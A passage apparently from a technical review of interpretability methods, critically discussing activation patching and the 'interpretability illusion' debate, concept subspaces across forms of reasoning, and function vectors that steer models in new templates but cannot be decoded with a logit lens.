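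Inside the MLP, the effect depended mostly on the ignored part and disappeared when the whole activation was replaced. Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT2-XL, where changing the activation along a single direction could switch the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They also found effective directions in GPT-2 Small after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions can exist regardless of what the MLP has learned.

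Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can include a component along those directions. In their calculation, even h₃, which carries x to the output, fails the test. Without the ignored component, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

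That calculation keeps the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, changes the output to 5. But rescaling also gives 5 for the suspicious combination of h₁ and h₂, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The toy example therefore cannot show whether removing the ignored part is a fair test in a real model.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch inside the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find the variable at all. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three of them with an effect this size would together change the answer. In the experiments on facts, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction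 may simply produce the other answer, in which case we learn nothing from it about how the model represents facts in general.

Both groups found the order of the names in the activation after layer 8, so the dispute doesn't count against patching there. It does suggest several safeguards for a test across templates:

- Patch the activation between layers, not the hidden numbers inside an MLP.
- Estimate the subspace from many facts and templates, and test it on others.
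- Replace the whole activation too, and be suspicious if only the subspace patch works.
- Report how often the answer changes as well as how far its score moves.
- Where possible, remove the part that the relevant later components ignore and repeat the patch.

After moving magnesium into template B, the researcher can also compare the patched activation with the real one for magnesium in B, because a full grid includes that combination. In the tiny network, this comparison would reveal the problem, because h₂ is 2 after the patch but 0 whenever the network really receives 5.

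### Ten directions for eighteen reasoning concepts

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, patched a PCA subspace across much larger changes of form. They wrote three examples of each of 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and set intersection, in six forms (English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps). They ran the 324 texts through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike a fact such as magnesium's atomic number, which has the single target 12, a concept such as modus ponens has no single target.

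At each layer, Yuan and Su averaged the last-token activations for each of 18 concepts over all its forms and examples, then kept ten principal components of these averages. Distances between activations depended much more on form than on concept in the full space, but the reverse was true in the ten-dimensional subspace. A probe trained on one form and tested on another identified the concept correctly 53% to 72% of the time in the subspace and 33% to 60% of the time in the full space, where chance was 5.6% for both. They built the subspace from all six forms, so these results do not show how well it works on a new form.

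For the patching test, they took the same concept from a different form and measured how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| Model | Ten concept directions | Ten ordinary PCA directions | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 90% | 65% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | 60% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 63% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 64% | 47% |

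Yuan and Su conclude that the ten directions are causally sufficient for reasoning across forms, but their test counts a patch as successful when the output does not change. A patch that did nothing would score 100%, and patching ten random directions scored about 99%. The test shows that exchanging coordinates along the ten directions they identified between forms rarely changes the output, which we'd also expect if the model hardly used those directions.

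Erasing the concept directions changed the model's predictions, which is some evidence that the model uses them. The divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after erasure was 0.05 to 0.43. Erasing only five directions that encode form produced a much larger divergence, 0.70 to 2.02. The paper gives no result for erasing random directions, so it's unclear how much of the smaller effect is specific to concepts.

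The exact patching scores are also uncertain because all five lie outside their reported 95% confidence intervals. Mistral's score equals the average given elsewhere for its best layer when patching from English into mathematics, so the table may show a favourable case.

Patching whole activations from English into mathematics preserved 65% to 73% of the likely tokens, but patching from English into code preserved only 16% to 22%. Yuan and Su attribute this gap to a difference between describing reasoning and setting out a procedure. But the activation at the last token is also used to predict the next token, so the gap may reflect differences in how code and prose continue. Testing with a different concept, and predicting how the output should change, would be much more informative.

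### Vectors that transfer but cannot be decoded

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tests whether an intervention produces the right answer in a new template. It uses *function vectors*, which represent tasks such as giving a country's capital. To compute the vector for each template, Nadaf averaged the last-token activations over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding a multiple of this vector to a new prompt's activation can make the model perform the task. The same vector is used for every country, so it does not encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

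With 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models, there were 4,032 ordered pairs of different templates. These are some of the results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Same template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 74% | 74% |
| Country to capital | 67% | 63% |
| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% |
| Past tense | 89% | 79% |
| Plural | 85% | 89% |

Transfer between styles, such as from a question to a function-like expression, was about as good as transfer within a style. Once the task was known, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely helped predict transfer. Nadaf reports each result at its best layer and multiplier, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

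Nadaf then applied the logit lens to activations without the added vector. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked, but the correct token was among the lens's top ten less than 10% of the time at every layer. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88%, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. A small nonlinear probe could recover the answer in five of these 10 cases. In the other five, neither the probe nor a lens with a correction for each layer could.

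The evidence that these answers are absent is weaker than it appears, because three of the last five cases concern the colours of objects. There are so few colours that a control probe trained on shuffled labels already had the correct label in its top ten at least 88% of the time, which left the probe being tested little room to do better.

Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap for capitals. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens counted as successful only if the answer's first token was among the predictions for the very next token. The lens result of 5.6% comes from Llama's last layer, where the lens amounts to the model's own next-token prediction. It would be surprising if Llama-3.1-8B almost never ranked the right capital among its ten most likely continuations.

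The transfer result doesn't depend on the lens. It shows that a task vector from one template can produce correct answers in another, but not that the model normally uses that direction to perform the task. Nadaf multiplied the vectors by up to 5, which can push an activation well outside its usual range. Replacing a fact's coordinates with those from another real prompt avoids this scaling, but may still create a combination that the model never produces itself.
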